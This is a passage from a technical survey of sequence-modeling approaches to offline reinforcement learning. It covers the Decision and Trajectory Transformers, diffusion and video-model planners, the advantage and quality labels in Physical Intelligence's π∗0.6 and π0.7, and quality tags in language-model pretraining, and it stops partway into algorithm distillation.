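Lee and colleagues set κ to 10, with returns from −20 to 100 after clipping each reward to between −1 and 1. When two returns differ by 30 points, this multiplies the odds of sampling the higher one over the lower one by about 12. If the network predicts a return of 10 with probability 80% and 40 with probability 20%, the program samples 40 about 75% of the time. If the network also gives a return of 100 a one-in-a-million chance, the program samples it less than 0.1% of the time. The targets are therefore high but plausible for the game and the situation.

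This is the same reweighting formula, with a graded outcome in place of success or failure. An episode counts as "expert" with a probability that rises exponentially with its return.

The training data covered 41 Atari games, with 4.1 billion steps from Q-learning agents at every stage from beginner to expert. A single network with 200 million parameters reached 126% of human performance, averaged over the middle half of the games, compared with 101% for the agents that produced the data. On 31 games, it beat a version of the same network trained by behavioral cloning. It failed badly on some games, scoring 5 on Bank Heist, where the cloning version scored 63. Agents trained on one game each still did better overall.

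These experiments are stronger evidence for the transformer's value than the robot benchmarks are. Lee and colleagues also trained a convolutional network with return conditioning. It beat CQL with the same type of network, but the transformer beat both. Larger transformers also played better, while CQL did not improve with size. A transformer trained on all the data outperformed one that cloned only the best 10% of episodes, the reverse of what Omori and colleagues later found for robots.

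### Searching instead of requesting

The Trajectory Transformer appeared at the same time as the Decision Transformer but uses a similar network to plan. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning as One Big Sequence Modeling Problem*, Janner, Li and Levine (2021) trained it to predict whole trajectories, including states and rewards, and then searched its predictions for a trajectory with high total reward.

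The Trajectory Transformer rounds every number in the state and action to one of a fixed set of values and uses a separate token for each number. Hopper's state has 11 numbers and its action has 3. With the reward and the return-to-go, that makes 16 tokens per step, compared with three for the Decision Transformer.

To choose an action, the program uses beam search, a method from language generation that extends several partial sequences at once and keeps the best. The program samples likely continuations from the network and ranks them by the rewards predicted so far plus the predicted return-to-go. A sequence with two mugs shelved and one more expected scores 3, so it ranks below a sequence with one shelved and three more expected, which scores 4. The agent carries out the first action of the best sequence, and then the program searches again.

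The network generates both the actions and their predicted results, so the search mostly stays near recorded behavior. But the predicted return-to-go, like the Q-value in the reweighting formula, estimates the return that the old controllers went on to achieve.

The Trajectory Transformer averaged 78.9 on the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, slightly above the Decision Transformer's 74.7. The difference was much larger in AntMaze, where few recorded trajectories reach the goal. The Decision Transformer averaged 11.8 there, while the Trajectory Transformer's planner averaged 84.0 after Janner and colleagues replaced the predicted return-to-go with a Q-function learned by dynamic programming. The method that supplied the Q-function averaged 63.2 on its own. However, the planner's search could take several seconds per action, too long for most robots.

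### Offline benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 the Decision Transformer had become a standard baseline. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) presents return-conditioned prediction as the main alternative to value learning from fixed data. New variants keep appearing, and *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) still tests one on D4RL against CQL and its contemporaries.

D4RL no longer separates the best methods well, because recent ones have largely saturated it when they train on the full datasets, according to *Higher-Order Action Supervision Makes A Strong Policy Class* (2026). That paper uses only 10,000 steps per D4RL task and adds OGBench, a newer benchmark with sparse rewards and more varied behavior. Most of the older evidence also comes from environments with little or no randomness, as *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) points out.

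Omori and colleagues doubt that the original Decision Transformer is ever the best choice for robots whose state is a short list of numbers. Value learning tends to do better when rewards are frequent, and filtered cloning does as well with less computation when they are sparse. They do not extend this doubt to every transformer, and the Atari results are a reason to keep the claim narrow.

Several newer variants bring back the Q-function that the Decision Transformer was designed to avoid. Yang and Zhang's version trains one alongside the transformer. During training, the program raises or lowers the requested return by a random amount and compares the actions predicted for the original and changed requests. If the higher request produced the action with the lower Q-value, the network is penalized. Yang and Zhang report that achieved returns then follow the requested ones much more closely.

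## Planning with diffusion and video models

A Decision Transformer predicts only the next action, and the Trajectory Transformer builds its plans one number at a time. A diffusion planner generates all the steps of a plan together, either as a table of states and actions or as a video. An engineer can condition the plan on an outcome, such as a high return, a mug in a particular place, or the completion of a written instruction.

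### From noise to a plan

Diffusion models became well known as image generators. In training, a program takes a recorded example x₀, mixes in random noise ε, and trains a network to predict that noise from the mixture. A step number k, running from 1 to K, sets the amount of noise:

xₖ = √ᾱₖ × x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₖ) × ε,

where ᾱₖ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. The loss is the squared difference between the true noise and the network's prediction, ε_θ(xₖ, k).

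Suppose one number in a trajectory is a gripper height of 0.5, ᾱₖ is 0.64 and the noise is 1.0. The mixture is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1.0 = 1.0. A correct prediction of the noise recovers the height, since (1.0 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. To predict the noise reliably, the network needs the hundreds of related numbers in the trajectory. For example, a height that doesn't fit the heights just before and after it is probably noisy.

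Sampling runs in the opposite direction, starting from a table of pure noise. In each round, the network estimates the noise, and the program removes part of it and usually adds a little fresh noise. After K rounds, the table resembles a recorded trajectory. Different starting noise leads to different trajectories, and without steering, good and bad behavior appear about as often as in the data.

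In *Policy-Guided Diffusion*, Jackson, Matthews and colleagues (2024) explain the advantage of generating all the time steps together, as a diffusion model does. A model that predicts one step at a time takes its own predictions as input for the next step, so its errors compound, and researchers typically stop after five steps or fewer.

### Two ways to steer the sampling

Write y for the desired outcome. Classifier guidance uses a separate network, trained on noisy trajectories, to estimate the probability of y. At each round, the program shifts the noise estimate along the gradient of that network:

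ε̂ = ε_θ(xₖ, k) − w × √(1 − ᾱₖ) × ∇ log p(y | xₖ).

The gradient shows how to change each number in the plan to make the outcome more likely, and the guidance weight w scales that change. The separate network can also predict a return or the distance to a goal.

Classifier-free guidance needs no separate network. The diffusion network receives the outcome as an extra input, but the program blanks it out in some of the training examples. The network therefore learns to predict the noise both with and without knowing the outcome. Sampling combines the two predictions:

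ε̂ = ε_θ(xₖ, ∅, k) + w × [ε_θ(xₖ, y, k) − ε_θ(xₖ, ∅, k)],

where ∅ stands for the blank. If the unconditional prediction for some number is 0.2 and the conditional one is 0.5, then w = 0 gives 0.2, w = 1 gives 0.5, and w = 2 gives 0.8, which is outside the range of both predictions.

Both methods are meant to sample trajectories with probability proportional to p(trajectory) × p(y | trajectory)ʷ. With w = 1, this is the reweighting formula applied to whole trajectories instead of single actions. A larger w gives the outcome more influence relative to the recorded behavior.

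### Diffuser

*Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Janner, Du and colleagues, 2022) introduced Diffuser, the first well-known planner of this kind. Diffuser represents a plan as a table in which each column holds the state and action for one time step. Each layer of the network combines information only from nearby columns, so one round of denoising can only make neighboring steps fit together, but many rounds make the whole plan coherent. After training only on straight paths, Diffuser could generate V-shaped paths by joining two straight ones where they crossed.

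The program steers its plans toward a high return with classifier guidance, using a network that predicts the return of a noisy plan. Janner and colleagues assume that the probability of a trajectory being "optimal" grows exponentially with its return, as Multi-Game Decision Transformers did when choosing targets.

Reaching a goal requires no reward. The program writes the current state into the first column and the goal into the last, and restores both after every round of denoising. The network fills in the columns between them. Image editors use the same method, called inpainting, to fill holes in photographs.

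The control loop for maximizing return has three steps:

1. The program observes the current state and fills a table with noise.
2. It denoises the table, applying the return gradient and restoring the first state in each round.
3. The agent carries out only the first action of the plan, and the program returns to step 1.

Diffuser did best when goals were distant or changed often. In mazes where the only reward is at the goal, it averaged 119.5, where 100 is a reference expert's score. IQL, a method that learns values offline, averaged 47.0. When the goal moved every episode, Diffuser scored 129.4 without retraining, while IQL with hindsight relabeling scored 16.9. On block-stacking tasks with a simulated arm, Diffuser scored 54.4 out of 100 and CQL scored 8.1.

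On D4RL's running and hopping robot tasks, which give a reward at every step, Diffuser averaged 77.5, about level with CQL's 77.6 and slightly below the Trajectory Transformer. When Janner and colleagues used Diffuser only to predict outcomes and had a conventional optimizer choose the actions, the combination did no better than random behavior. Optimizers tend to find plans that exploit a learned model's errors, whereas sampling tends to produce plans that resemble the data.

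### Decision Diffuser

In Decision Diffuser, the diffusion network generates only states. A second, small network, called an inverse dynamics model, takes two consecutive states and outputs the action that leads from one to the other. Ajay, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Is Conditional Generative Modeling all you need for Decision-Making?*, generated actions separately because the forces on a robot's joints change abruptly and are hard to generate by diffusion. In a block-pushing test, the separation raised success from 71.8% to 84.7% when the actions were joint forces, but made almost no difference when they were smoother position commands.

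Decision Diffuser uses classifier-free guidance. It scales all returns to between 0 and 1, then requests a return of 1 with a guidance weight w between 1.2 and 1.8. It also halves the variance of the noise added during sampling. On one Hopper dataset, halving the variance gave a score of 111.8, compared with 107.1 for the full variance and 104.3 for no added noise.

Decision Diffuser averaged 81.8 on the nine D4RL datasets, ahead of CQL's 77.6. Ajay and colleagues list Diffuser at 75.3, slightly below the figure in the Diffuser paper. In D4RL's simulated kitchen, Decision Diffuser averaged 61, compared with 51.2 for CQL.

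The outcome can also be a constraint or a skill, and the program can combine several by adding their effects:

ε̂ = ε_θ(xₖ, ∅, k) + w × Σᵢ [ε_θ(xₖ, yᵢ, k) − ε_θ(xₖ, ∅, k)].

In a toy example, each recorded path had one of two labels, "ends inside a large circle" or "ends outside a smaller one". When the model was conditioned on both labels, 91.3% of its paths ended in the ring between the circles. In block stacking, 63.8% of its attempts satisfied combinations of constraints that no demonstration had shown together, about the same rate as for single constraints. A model of a four-legged robot that had learned bounding and pacing separately could switch between them within one run.

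How conditions are combined matters. When Ajay and colleagues gave the network the sum of the two gait labels as a single input, it generated no recognizable gait, because it had never been trained on such an input. The network also generated incoherent motion when given conditions that no trajectory can satisfy together.

### Plans in the form of video

A table of joint angles is specific to one kind of robot, but any robot with a camera can produce video. *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) therefore replaces the states with images and the requested return with text. Its system, UniPi, takes the current camera image and an instruction such as "put a red block right of a cyan block", and generates a video of the task being done. Because the training videos show instructions being carried out, conditioning on the instruction requests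 success without a reward.

UniPi generates a few widely spaced video frames, then fills in the frames between them. The network receives the current image while denoising each frame, which helps keep the objects and background the same across frames. An inverse dynamics model then converts the frames into actions. Only this small model needs recordings labeled with actions, so the video generator can also learn from ordinary internet videos.

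In a simulated block-arranging task, UniPi completed 59.1% of placement instructions and 53.2% of instructions about relative position. For instructions held out of training, it completed 60.1% and 46.1%, respectively. No other method, including a model that generated actions directly by diffusion, exceeded 20% on any of these tests. Without the starting image as an input, UniPi's success on placement fell to about 13%.

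Du and colleagues also report 77.1% success on real-robot footage, but they measured this by having a classifier judge the last frame of each generated video, without running the plans on a robot.

### Real robots in 2026

The strongest recent systems start from large pretrained video generators, and many generate video and actions together. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, split the task of their system, DreamZero, into two factors:

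P(video, actions | history, instruction) = P(video | history, instruction) × P(actions | video, history).

The second factor is an inverse dynamics model, but DreamZero learns both factors in one 14-billion-parameter network, which generates 1.6 seconds of actions at a time. The training data for its two-armed robot came from about 500 hours of varied human teleoperation.

*Cosmos Policy* (2026) describes a smaller, 2-billion-parameter system that outputs a sequence of actions, images of the situation after those actions, and a value. It can act on the first sequence it generates, or generate several, predict where each leads, and carry out the one with the highest predicted value. *World Dreamer v5-lite* (2026) describes a system that also combines predictions of the world with actions.

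The usual competitors are vision-language-action models such as π0.5, which produce actions directly from images and an instruction.

| System | Real-robot test | Result | Strongest competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos Policy | Two-armed tasks, after training on demonstrations of them | 93.6% average score | Lower |
| World Dreamer v5-lite | Four tasks | 78.8% success | 65.0% |
| DreamZero, two-armed robot | Familiar tasks with new objects and places | 62.2% task progress | 27.4% |
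| DreamZero, two-armed robot | Unfamiliar tasks, such as untying shoelaces | 39.5% task progress | 16.3% |
| DreamZero, single arm | Unfamiliar tasks | 22.5% success | 12.5% |

The rows cannot be ranked against each other because the tasks differ greatly in difficulty and task progress gives credit for partly finished work. The last row compares nine successes with five, from only 40 attempts per system. Even so, DreamZero led on both robots and on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. Adding only 10 to 20 minutes of video of other robots or people doing the unfamiliar tasks, with no action data, improved its progress on those tasks by a further 42% in relative terms.

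Simulated benchmarks are now less informative. On LIBERO, a common set of simulated robot-arm tasks, Cosmos Policy reached 98.5%, and *DiffWAM* (2026) reports 98.7% for a similar model. That model reached 92.5% on RoboTwin 2.0, but 37.4% when trained only on uncluttered scenes.

A plan can also start from the motion of an object. *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling* (2026) takes the path an object should follow, generates a video of a robot moving it that way, and infers the robot's actions from the video with an inverse dynamics model. It succeeded 90% of the time, the best result in its comparison.

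### Plans that cannot happen

The sampling procedure doesn't enforce the laws of physics. A diffusion model can only learn from data which motions are possible, so it may generate a mug that passes through the edge of a shelf. Du and colleagues warn that a video model can invent objects when the camera captures only part of the scene. Most of DreamZero's failures also began with a wrong motion in the generated video, which the robot usually carried out accurately.

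Such errors are easy to miss because a video can look realistic while showing a motion that the given actions would not produce. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) therefore scores a generated video's visual validity separately from how closely the gripper follows its true path. In *ActTrail*, Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured the practical effect by having people judge from predicted videos whether 52 real-robot attempts had succeeded. People were right in 94.2% of cases with the ActTrail model, which first predicts how points in the image will move, and in 82.7% with an earlier model, DreamDojo.

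This matters most for systems that compare several candidate plans. *Learning What Actions Change* (2026) points out that an error in a predicted image can change both the predicted result and the next action, because the policy chooses that action from the image.

Training only on successes makes the problem worse, because a model that has only seen good grips has little basis for predicting what a bad one would do. It needs that knowledge to compare candidate plans, though not to imitate successes. *Cosmos Policy* reports that demonstrations alone were not enough for effective planning. Its developers let the robot practice, recorded its failures and successes, and trained the model further on those records to predict future images and values. Choosing among candidate plans then raised task completion by 12.5% on two difficult tasks.

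Strong guidance can also produce impossible plans, because it can push a half-finished plan into a region where the network's noise estimates are wrong. Jackson and colleagues reduce this risk by applying the guidance gradient only to the actions and letting the diffusion model adjust the states to match. Their trajectories followed the true dynamics more closely than those of a model that predicts one step at a time.

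### Misread actions and lucky plans

Even a feasible plan fails if the program recovers the wrong actions from it. An inverse dynamics model is reliable only for pairs of states like those in its training data, as Ajay and colleagues note, so an unusual plan can lead to a wrong action. Images also leave out information, so two frames of a gripper around a mug may look the same whether the grip is firm or loose.

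One remedy is to generate video and actions together. The part of such a model that produces the actions can be small. When *Faster-WAM* (2026) cut it from 28 layers to one, success rose from 95.1% to 96.4% on LIBERO and from 43.0% to 53.6% on a harder version. This result, like DreamZero's failures, suggests that predicting the right future is now more difficult than producing the actions.

Chance causes a different kind of error. Suppose an arm can slide a mug along a narrow ledge, where it falls half the time, or carry it safely by a slower route. A plan conditioned on a quick success may show the mug sliding along the ledge and staying on. The inverse dynamics model can supply the push, but the mug will still fall half the time.

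Ajay and colleagues tested this in the block-pushing task by replacing some of the robot's actions with random ones, both in the training data and at test time. Decision Diffuser's success rate fell from 84.7% with no random actions to 41.3% when 15% were random. Part of that drop reflects a harder task, since CQL also fell, from 73.2% to 42.2%. But Decision Diffuser lost its lead over CQL, which Ajay and colleagues attribute to high returns that came from luck.

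### Replanning and its cost

The simplest way to correct a flawed plan is to carry out only its beginning, then replan from what actually happened. UniPi carried out each plan to the end in its experiments to save computation. DreamZero replaces the predicted frames in its memory with real camera images after each sequence of actions, so errors in one generated video don't carry over into the next. The model in *Faster-WAM* predicts 32 actions and carries out 24 before replanning.

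Replanning helps less when outcomes depend on luck. Decision Diffuser replanned after every action in the random-action test and still lost its advantage. A new plan starts from the true state, but an unlucky outcome, such as a mug falling to the floor, may already have happened.

Frequent replanning also requires fast sampling. UniPi could take a minute to generate one detailed video. Decision Diffuser took 1.26 seconds per action with 100 denoising steps. Starting from the previous plan with some noise added, instead of pure noise, reduced this to 0.48 seconds with no loss of performance, or 0.21 seconds with very little loss.

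A basic version of DreamZero took 5.7 seconds to generate 1.6 seconds of action. Ye and colleagues cut the generation time to about 0.15 seconds on newer hardware, and the robot keeps moving while the network computes the next actions. Among other changes, they ran the two predictions for classifier-free guidance on separate processors. They also trained the network further on clean actions paired with very noisy video, which let it produce usable actions after a single round of denoising.

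### Guidance added after training

Guidance can also correct or redirect a finished policy without retraining it. Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, start with a diffusion policy, which generates a short sequence of actions from the current image. They then train a separate dynamics model to predict, from that image and a candidate action sequence, what the scene will look like much later. The user provides pictures of desired and undesired outcomes. The guidance score is

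d = log Σᵢ exp(−‖ẑ − zᵢ⁺‖² / σ) − log Σⱼ exp(−‖ẑ − zⱼ⁻‖² / σ),

where ẑ is the predicted outcome, zᵢ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the desired and undesired pictures, all encoded as lists of numbers, and σ sets how quickly a picture's influence fades with distance. The score rises as the prediction approaches a desired picture and falls as it approaches an undesired one. During sampling, its gradient takes the place of the classifier gradient.

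On simulated tasks such as opening a drawer or pressing a switch, DynaGuide produced the requested behavior 70% of the time, nearly nine times as often as the unguided policy. A goal-conditioned policy, trained to take a picture of the goal as input, was almost perfect on the same tasks. But when the pictures showed the right drawer position with everything else arranged at random, the goal-conditioned policy succeeded less than 10% of the time, and DynaGuide did 5.4 times better. The goal-conditioned policy had never trained on such pictures, whereas DynaGuide only compares them with its predictions.

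On a real robot, DynaGuide made an existing cup-moving policy choose the requested color in 72.5% of attempts and find a red cup hidden behind a gray one in 80%. Guidance that is too strong can produce incoherent movements. Du and Song counter this by repeating each denoising step several times, which gives the original policy more chances to correct the actions.

*ReGuide* (Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar gradient to bring a robot back when it drifts away from its demonstrations. The method divides each task into phases and measures how far the predicted outcome is from typical states in the current phase. It applies guidance only when this distance is between two thresholds, because guidance could spoil a correct action at smaller distances and the dynamics model's predictions are unreliable at larger ones.

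The program then keeps the guided attempts that succeeded and trains the policy on them. The table gives success rates on four simulated tasks, with the best of several training variants in the last column.

| Task | Original policy | With guidance only | After training on guided successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can | 49.2% | 50.1% | 72.3% |
| Square | 56.3% | 58.4% | 73.4% |
| Transport | 46.6% | 51.4% | 70.6% |
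| Tool Hang | 3.1% | 3.8% | 24.0% |

Guidance alone achieved little, and most of the gain came from the training. The original policies had learned from only 10 to 80 demonstrations, so they had plenty of room to improve. Lin and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

Training on guided attempts helped more than training on the same number of unguided ones, so the number of attempts doesn't fully explain the improvement. Guidance supplied recoveries that the original policy rarely made, while reweighting can't add actions that are missing from the data.

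## Quality labels in large robot and language models

In November 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence released π∗0.6, a robot model that receives the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" just before it generates an action. In training, this label indicates whether the action that follows was better than usual. When the robot is working, the label is always "positive".

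*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method called RECAP. RECAP starts from π0.6, a vision-language-action model that combines a 4-billion-parameter vision-language network with a smaller network that generates movements by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. Language models had used similar labels for good and bad text since 2023.

### How an action gets its label

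The method uses a second network, the value function, to determine which actions count as better than usual. People mark each recorded episode as a success or a failure. Each step receives a reward of −1, and a failed episode receives a large additional penalty at the end. In a successful episode, the return-to-go is therefore the negative of the number of steps remaining.

The value function learns to predict this return from the camera images and the instruction. It fits the observed returns without dynamic programming, so its predictions reflect the performance of the people and earlier models that produced the data. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that a Q-function could do better in principle, but they found the simpler method very reliable.

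During practice on a task, the program computes an action's advantage by looking 50 steps ahead, or about one second at the robot's rate of 50 commands per second:

advantage = rewards over the next 50 steps + V(50 steps later) − V(now).

Suppose the value function predicts −400 now, meaning 400 steps to go. If it predicts −320 after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = +30, because the robot made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot instead drops a cup during those 50 steps and the prediction falls to −500, the advantage is −150.

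An action is positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold for that task. Amin and colleagues set the threshold so that about 30% of the demonstration data count as positive in pretraining, and generally about 40% of the robot's own attempts later.

Labeling single actions helps to find the cause of a failure. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), gives the example of a robot that grasps a portafilter, the handled coffee basket of an espresso machine, at the wrong angle and therefore struggles to insert it. If the value function detects the bad grasp, its prediction drops at that point, and a competent attempt at insertion can still get a positive label. Labeling the whole episode would give both actions the same label.

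The full method has four steps:

1. The value function and the policy train on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots and tasks.
2. The policy trains further on demonstrations of one task, all with positive labels.
3. The robot practices the task. People judge the outcomes and sometimes take over by remote control to correct a mistake.
4. The value function trains on all the data for the task, the program computes new labels, and the policy trains on them. The process then returns to step 3.

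Both networks restart from their pretrained versions in each round, which Amin and colleagues found helps prevent drift. The finished robot doesn't use the value function, so the method adds no computation at run time.

### Why failures stay in the data

If a robot simply copied its own practice, it would learn to repeat its mistakes. Physical Intelligence prefers to keep and label every attempt rather than discard the bad ones, because it argues that models generalize best with a lot of data. A failed episode may also contain many good actions before the one that ruined it.

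Human corrections always receive a positive label, whatever the value function would assign. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that experts correct mistakes well. In the conference version, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) note that operators don't always act optimally and that taking over can disrupt the task. They use corrections mainly to fix large mistakes, and have the robot learn from the successes and failures of its own practice.

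This choice slightly changes what the robot imitates, because "positive" now means either that the value function rated the action highly or that a person performed it as a correction. If operators correct mistakes slowly, the policy conditioned on the positive label will imitate some of that slowness.

### Espresso, laundry and boxes

Amin and colleagues tested the method on a robot with two arms and three cameras. They measured success rate and throughput (successes per hour). The table compares the final models with the model before it practiced on the robot.

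| Task | Time limit | Effect of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | Throughput up 50% over two rounds; success above 90% |
| Fold a button-up shirt, among the hardest of 11 kinds of laundry | 500 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso | 200 seconds | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved; success above 90% |
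| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 seconds | Throughput doubled after two rounds, having first dropped; about 90% success at folding and labeling |

The espresso robot ran for 13 hours without interruption, and the box robot assembled packaging in a real factory. In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, it succeeded 97% of the time.

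Amin and colleagues tested the labels by comparing RECAP with two alternative methods trained on the same T-shirt data. Advantage-weighted regression clones the recorded actions but gives better ones more weight, so the worst have almost no influence. It reached a reasonable success rate but produced slower policies. PPO, the policy-optimization method from earlier sections, was stable only with very small updates and performed poorly. Both methods had far lower throughput than RECAP and struggled to improve on the pre-practice model.

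That is good evidence for labeling on one task, but weaker evidence about PPO in general, because here PPO had to learn from data the robots had already collected.

Removing the robot's own practice from the T-shirt data, leaving only demonstrations and corrections, also made the result worse. Amin and colleagues found that the relative value of practice and corrections varied by task, but using both usually worked best.

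### Why the developers chose a threshold

π∗0.6 can also use classifier-free guidance, since the program omits the label from 30% of training examples. Applied to actions, the guidance weight w gives

new policy ∝ unlabeled policy × (positive-labeled policy / unlabeled policy)ʷ.

Setting w = 1 gives the positive-labeled policy. An earlier method, CFGRL, labeled as positive every action with an advantage above zero, then raised w at run time. Amin and colleagues found that high values of w push actions toward the edge of what the model has learned, which can make the robot move too aggressively.

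Suppose the unlabeled policy closes the gripper slowly 60% of the time, at medium speed 30% and fast 10%. With a positive label, the probabilities are 30%, 45% and 25%. Raising w to 5 makes the robot close its gripper fast about 81% of the time. Fast closing was the rarest action in the data, so the network had the fewest examples from which to learn when it is safe.

Raising the threshold instead changes which recorded actions count as positive. The demonstrations of T-shirt folding were successful but slow, so Amin and colleagues raised the threshold until only about 10% of the data qualified. The robot still imitated movements that a person or robot had carried out, but the selected movements were faster. Changing the threshold requires retraining, however, whereas w can be changed at any time. Guidance has no effect on the part of the model that generates text and other discrete tokens.

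They still used moderate weights of between 1.5 and 2.5 where these helped. The conference version says the choice of threshold worked well in practice but may not be optimal, and calls for more systematic tests.

### Speed, quality and mistakes in π0.7

A separately trained specialist for every task is inconvenient. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a single model, released in April 2026, that handles many tasks and robots. It has about 5 billion parameters and replaces the advantage label with three others:

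- **Speed** is the length of the episode, rounded to the nearest 500 steps.
- **Quality** is a score from 1 to 5 for the whole episode.
- **Mistake** says whether the robot made an error in the current segment, such as a missed grasp.

People supply the quality and mistake labels. At run time, the engineer requests quality 5, no mistake, and an episode length at the 15th percentile of recorded episodes of the task, which is fast but well within the range of the data.

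These labels make the method more like the Decision Transformer, because with a reward of −1 per step, requesting a short successful episode is the same as requesting a high return. Using one label for a whole episode has a weakness that RECAP avoided, since a late fumble makes every earlier action count as slow. The mistake label partly corrects for this because it applies to a segment.

The prompt can also include subgoal images that show what each camera should see in the near future. A separate world model generates these images from the current view, the labels and an instruction such as "open the fridge door". It started as a 14-billion-parameter image generator and editor, so it can use knowledge learned from the web. It makes new images whenever the instruction changes or four seconds have passed. With such an image, predicting the action becomes much like the inverse-dynamics problem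 from the previous section.

Training includes generated images as well as real ones, so that the policy learns to handle the generator's flaws. The subgoal images were critical in a test where the robot had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although the developers had only collected data for the opposite direction. They also helped a large industrial robot fold shirts, although no laundry data had been collected on it. It succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 80.6% for ten experienced operators who were also using that robot to fold shirts for the first time.

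Ai and colleagues compared π0.7 with the π∗0.6 specialists on the espresso, laundry and box tasks. The single model achieved similar success rates, and its throughput was higher on difficult laundry and boxes. But its training data included the specialists' practice, which Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), describes as distilling the specialists' experience into one model. So the result doesn't show that human labels could have replaced the value function.

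Removing either the labels or the recorded practice made π0.7 worse on all four tasks, with the largest losses in throughput.

### Labeling compared with filtering

When the outcome is pass-or-fail, labeling and filtering aim for the same policy, but a filtered clone trains only on the successes. A labeled model trains on all the data, so it has to learn how behavior differs between the two labels. If it ignores the label, it imitates the mixture of successes and failures.

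Ai and colleagues tested quality labels on T-shirt folding. They sorted human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of them, with and without labels. As they added poorer data, the model trained with labels kept improving, while the one trained without them could get worse.

These experiments all come from the company that developed the models. Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *RePO-VLA*, provide an outside test. They trained the older π0.5 with a value between 0 and 1 as an extra input, and always requested 1 at run time. Successful episodes and corrections receive 1, and the actions that led to a corrected mistake receive 0. In an episode that failed completely, the label starts at an estimate of the progress made and shrinks with time:

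label = estimated progress × (1 − fraction of the episode elapsed)³.

When estimated progress is 0.8, an action one tenth of the way through receives about 0.58, and one at the halfway point receives 0.1. Early actions therefore keep much of their credit, while those just before the failure receive almost none.

Liufu and colleagues tested towel folding with and without disturbances, such as a person moving the towel:

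| Training data | Undisturbed | Disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Successes only | 40% | 20% |
| Successes, failures and corrections, without labels | 20% | 20% |
| The same mixed data, with labels | 70% | 70% |

The models in the last two rows share their data, starting point and training budget, so comparing them isolates the effect of the labels. In a further test, requesting a label of 0 instead of 1 reduced success from 22 of 30 attempts to 14. The label clearly influenced the robot, but the robot still folded the towel almost half the time with the label for poor performance.

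Labels were less effective with less data. With 50 recovery episodes for each of four tasks, the labeled model succeeded in 30% of disturbed attempts, compared with 37.5% for an earlier stage of the same model trained only on demonstrations and corrections. Liufu and colleagues think the failures and recoveries were too sparse for the model to learn the difference.

They also compared their method with an outside reproduction of RECAP's offline part, on water pouring and towel folding. With 100 recovery episodes, RECAP averaged 75% undisturbed and 60% disturbed, while their method averaged 70% and 65%. The original π0.5 averaged 35% and 20%. Each task had ten trials, so a five-point gap in the average across the two tasks is a single trial, and the two labeling methods performed about equally well. Both did much better than π0.5, but they also had recovery data that π0.5 lacked, so the improvement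 can't be attributed to the labels alone.

### Good and bad tags for text

In language models, a sentence or document replaces the action. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces the idea to CTRL, a 2019 model whose training documents began with codes for their source. A user could then choose a style by entering a code.

Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, conditioned a language model on text quality. A scoring model rated the training text, and a tag before each passage marked it as good or bad. The language model trained on both kinds, then generated text after the "good" tag. This reduced undesirable output by up to a factor of ten, and the model performed about as well on other tasks as one trained with ordinary pretraining.

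The reweighting formula shows why the scoring model matters. Suppose 5% of passages are insulting, and the scoring model tags 90% of those as bad, along with 10% of harmless passages. Among passages with a good tag, insults then make up 0.05 × 0.1 / (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.9), or about 0.6%. A perfect predictor conditioned on the good tag would still produce insults at that rate, because the scoring model tagged some insulting passages as good.

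*Introspective X Training* (2026) uses five ratings, from low to high, rather than two labels. It places either a rating or a written critique explaining the rating before each document. When fine-tuning on conversations, it puts the rating or critique in the system message, the instructions that precede a conversation. The ratings are ordinary words, like the advantage text in π∗0.6, so the model needs no new vocabulary.

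*Steerable by Design* (2026) replaces the single tag with many features of the upcoming text. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into more recognizable parts. Its designers wanted to prevent the preceding text from changing the model's behavior in unwanted ways. An ordinary language model has to infer what kind of source it is continuing:

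P(next word | text) = Σ P(next word | text, source) × P(source | text),

where the sum runs over the possible sources.

Suppose a careful source makes errors in 2% of sentences and a careless one in 30%. If the text so far implies a 90% chance that the source is careful, the model's error rate is 4.8%. A few sloppy sentences from a user might lower that chance to 40%, which would raise the error rate to 18.8%. If a separate input specifies the careful source, the model doesn't have to infer the source from the text, and the rate stays at 2%, provided the model has learned to follow that input.

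An engineer controls a robot's advantage label, but a chatbot's users write much of its input and could add their own label. To prevent this, the model in *Steerable by Design* receives its features through a separate encoder, so the text cannot alter them.

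## Transformers that learn from the history in their input

A Decision Transformer does not learn from new attempts after training. If it controls a robot arm that drops an unfamiliar kind of mug ten times, the next attempt will probably be no better unless an engineer retrains the network. In-context reinforcement learning lets a model improve while its weights stay fixed, because its input holds a growing record of actions and the rewards that followed.

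One way to build such a model is to train it to predict a learner's actions instead of an expert's. Both kinds of records show what to do once the task is known, but a learner's records also show how to find out what the task is, because they run from clumsy first attempts to skilled later ones.

### Predicting a learner

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, trained a transformer on such records in three steps:

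1. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns each of many tasks from scratch, and the program saves everything it does, in order.
2. The transformer trains to predict each action from the current observation and the history before it, across several episodes.
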